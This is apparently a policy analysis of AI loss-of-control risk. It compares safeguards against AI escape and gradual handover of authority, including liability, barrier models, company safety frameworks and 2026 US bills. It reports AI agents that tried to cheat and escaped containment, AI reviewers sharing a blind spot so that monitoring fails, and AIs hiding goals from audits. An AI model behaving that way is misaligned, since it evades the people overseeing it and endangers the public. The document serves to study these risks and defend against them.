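One safeguard is to keep some staff who can still do the work without AI. Suppose a port needs 50 human schedulers to handle all its cargo, food makes up 15% of that cargo, and training new schedulers takes six months. Ten schedulers kept in practice could handle a fifth of the cargo immediately, which is enough to keep the food moving. Paying ten people instead of 50 is fairly cheap, but a rival that doesn't pay them can still charge less, so the government would have to fund these jobs or require every port to have them. Nobody has tested such a reserve against a real loss of AI management, and schedulers who never do the job will forget how.

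**Liability.** The shipping company dismissed its human approvers when the cost of the AI's mistakes fell to $1 million a year, because a team costing $1 million could save only $750,000. Suppose the mistakes also do $2 million of damage a year to other people. If the company were liable for that damage too, the team would save it $2.25 million, so the company would keep the team.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published a model state law in July that would instead make the AI's developer pay. Developers would face strict liability for catastrophic harm, which means they would pay even if they had taken reasonable care. They could not use contracts to shift that liability to their customers. Victims would not have to prove "negligence, defect, or absence of human control", so a developer could not defend itself by showing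 that a customer's employee had signed the order.

Liability is meant to make developers fix their models before release. The incentive is strongest for disasters that a company can afford, because any damage beyond its assets costs it nothing extra. At $1 million per death, ten million deaths would come to $10 trillion, more than any developer could pay. Liability also requires an injury, and people could lose control of an economy over many years without suffering one that a court would recognise.

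**Limits on AI-run companies.** In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Sotala suggested that regulation might deal with corporations that put near-human AIs in charge of daily business, but that effective rules would have to get many details right. One detail is what the rule limits. A company can easily satisfy a law requiring human directors, like Delaware's, by appointing people who sign whatever the AI produces. A rule that no single AI model may run more than a third of a region's ports would be harder to satisfy in name only. It would also limit how many ports a fault in one model could affect, although rival models could still share goals or weaknesses.

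**Public reporting.** Governments mostly ask AI companies to report incidents, but a gradual handover of control may not produce an incident until its last step. A report on delegation would instead need to state which decisions a company's AI makes alone, how often people overruled it in the last year, and when the company last worked for a day without it. Publishing every detail would show an escaped AI which places depend most on software, so the regulator could publish totals for each industry and keep the names of individual companies confidential.

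### Alignment and slower development

Better alignment works against both scenarios because misaligned goals are their common cause. It is also robust to misplaced trust. If halving the chance of misaligned goals encouraged so much delegation that the handover figure rose from 0.10 to 0.15, the total would still be only

0.15 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.85) = 0.0289

Handover would have to rise above 0.25 to cancel the gain.

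However, alignment can't prevent harm from AIs that do exactly what their owners want. The revised estimate for handover catastrophes was 0.064, including the cases without misaligned goals. Halving the chance of misaligned goals lowers it only to

0.15 × 0.12 + 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.052

A failure of alignment would also be harder to notice than a failure of any other safeguard. Anthropic's audits found less misaligned behaviour over time, but an AI with a hidden goal would also behave well. Present methods therefore reduce ordinary misbehaviour but do not establish that a powerful AI has the goals its developers intended.

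Slower development would give researchers more time to solve that problem. It could also delay an intelligence explosion and let governments prepare before companies hand over more authority. If it halved the chance of the escape scenario and lowered the chance of misaligned goals from 0.3 to 0.25, the total would fall from 0.0435 to about 0.031. But if only the careful companies slow down, careless rivals might build the most powerful AIs. If that raised the chance of misaligned goals to 0.4 and changed nothing else, the total would rise to 0.058.

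Many people in the AI industry want a coordinated slowdown. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. This request implies that the tools were not ready, so the idea remains largely untested.

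Slowing AI labs would not by itself stop a gradual handover of control. Companies could keep giving authority to the models they already have, and people who can do the work without AI, such as port schedulers, would still retire.

### When several barriers fail together

Sienicki and Sienicki's October 2026 failure-mode analysis lists six barriers between a dangerous AI and a permanent catastrophe: alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. The order is only illustrative. For example, a criminal with an obedient AI gets past alignment without anything failing.

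Applying the list to July 2026 shows which defences held. The agents tried to cheat, so alignment failed. Evaluation partly worked, because OpenAI was testing their hacking skills at the time. Containment failed, and so did governance when staff let the run continue in June. Intervention came late but succeeded, so the recovery barrier was not seriously tested.

The analysis warns against treating barriers as independent. If three AI reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous orders and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% get past all three. But if the reviewers run on the same model and share a blind spot that covers 5% of dangerous orders, at least 5% get through, however many such reviewers the company adds. That is 50 times as many as with three independent reviewers. The onion contract at Anthropic's shop was a small example of this problem.

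Sienicki and Sienicki also show why the recovery rate alone is a poor measure of success. In an invented case, the chance of a catastrophe that humanity can recover from is 4%, and the chance of one it can't recover from is 1%. Humanity would recover from 80% of catastrophes. A safeguard that prevents three quarters of the recoverable ones leaves a 1% chance of each kind, so the recovery rate falls to 50%. The safeguard still makes people much safer, because it cuts the total chance of catastrophe from 5% to 2%.

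The six barriers suit the escape scenario. The paper treats a gradual loss of human influence separately and proposes other protections for it: retained expertise, a right to contest decisions, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives to the AIs. These have to be in place well before a crisis. The paper doesn't estimate how likely any barrier is to fail, so it helps an analyst find missing safeguards but not decide how much to spend on each.

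### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues reviewed published definitions of loss of control and found no agreement on how bad or how lasting it must be. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on a graph of severity against persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, and used economic impact as a rough measure of both. This led them to three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event.
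- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The Hugging Face incident looks like a deviation, since people contained it within weeks and nobody has reported damage on a national scale. An escape that ends in extinction falls in the strict category. The bounded category is so wide that it could include both a costly regional blackout and an attack that kills ten million people before governments stop it, although the two call for very different preparations.

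The scale fits the handover scenario badly. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. A world in which people live comfortably but can't change how AIs run it would be highly persistent but would at first cause almost no measurable economic harm.

Their idea of a "state of vulnerability" applies better to a handover. Society reaches this state when AIs have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. The trigger could be misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach this state because of economic and strategic pressure, and is then highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely. They give no probabilities, but small yearly risks add up. With an invented 2% chance of a trigger each year, the chance of at least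 one in 30 years is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

One recommendation is to hold the danger in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, limits on deployment and emergency plans that officials can use quickly. These measures would have to work every year. Reducing the AIs' authority would instead end society's vulnerability, as long as this happened before the AIs had much to gain from resisting.

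### The companies' own frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first one in 2023 and that 11 other companies have followed. These documents became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

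OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The last two are directly relevant to the escape scenario. A separate OpenAI *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal obligations, adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. Both documents cover what OpenAI's models can do and how the company handles them, but neither lists the authority that customers give an AI as a risk.

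The summer of 2026 tested whether OpenAI's framework binds the company. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the July attack appeared to have reached the "critical" level, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. eWeek reported that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and began rewriting the framework. The pause was a concession, but it covered only one planned run and came after the break-out. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra even though it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating.

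The threshold for self-improvement may also come too late. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes two conditions, either of which makes a model "Critical". One is a superhuman AI research scientist. The other is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. If "several" means four, OpenAI will have made 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it has to stop. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was a doubling of the pace, and even that took 11 weeks to assess.

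The critic adds that nobody has defined a "generational" improvement, and proposes a measurable limit. Developers would halt once an independent body judged that AIs could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. This limit is easier to check, though task length is only an indirect sign that an intelligence explosion is near.

Anthropic has moved away from promises to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a person who led the work on the new policy, acknowledges that earlier versions gave the impression that Anthropic would pause under some conditions even if other developers did not. Its author takes responsibility for the change and prefers published risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has sections on all three. Anthropic says that since April, a trust that helps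 govern the company may request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

GovAI thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It leaves open whether the change will do good overall, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors react. The invented figures for slower development illustrate the concerns on both sides of the argument, since a pause by one careful company could help or hurt depending on who takes the lead. Risk reports can interrupt an escape only if someone who reads them has the power to stop the company.

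### Laws and the bills of December 2026

Existing laws mainly make developers more visible. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the European Union, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the usefulness of this requirement depends on what counts as a "serious incident". These reports could help officials notice an escape, but they could miss a gradual handover. For example, a shipping company that puts an AI in charge is not a developer, and it has no incident to report while business goes well.

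*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Distinctive powers | Escape scenario | Handover scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; limits on how fast capabilities grow | Best coverage, because testing comes before a company uses a model internally | Makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties, but doesn't focus on customers who delegate |
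| MONITOR Act | Approval before a developer can release a model | Strongest at release, though an AI could escape during training or tests | Affects which AIs companies can buy more than what they let them do |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Covers sudden disasters | Largely leaves it open |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Its sponsors' November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The regulator could require "meaningful human oversight" inside AI companies, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. That would address the mixed scenario in which AIs take over their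 own developer. The requirement would not apply to the shipping company unless it trained advanced models itself.

The FRONTIER Act illustrates how a definition can exclude a whole scenario. The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in "a single incident". If ten million people died in 250,000 local food shortages, with 40 deaths in each, no single shortage would be large enough to count. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that version covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would also miss a dangerous handover to many smaller systems.

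Other proposals address single steps. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems, to report incidents and to keep forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. A developer's switch is useful while the AI still runs on the developer's machines, but it can't stop a copy running elsewhere. In a handover, shutting down the AI that runs the ports might cut off a region's food, so the law would protect people only if someone had also kept the ports ready to run without AI.

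The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal centre track how far AIs do AI research by themselves, which would help detect an intelligence explosion but not stop one. Two proposals from September go further. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes Representative Ro Khanna's plan to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If the bans worked, they would remove most of the risk of sudden escape, but companies could still hand over control to AIs that were merely good at business.

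In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that three Senate AI proposals had no timetable for a vote. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in December 2026, most of its measures would not start until mid-2028, because they take effect after 18 months. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before those measures would apply. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, so for the first year and a half the law would depend mainly on officials noticing a danger in time to use that power.

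The executive branch is moving faster. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced AI until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors can examine how a developer tests and contains its models, but they would have to visit its customers to find out how much authority the customers have given the models.
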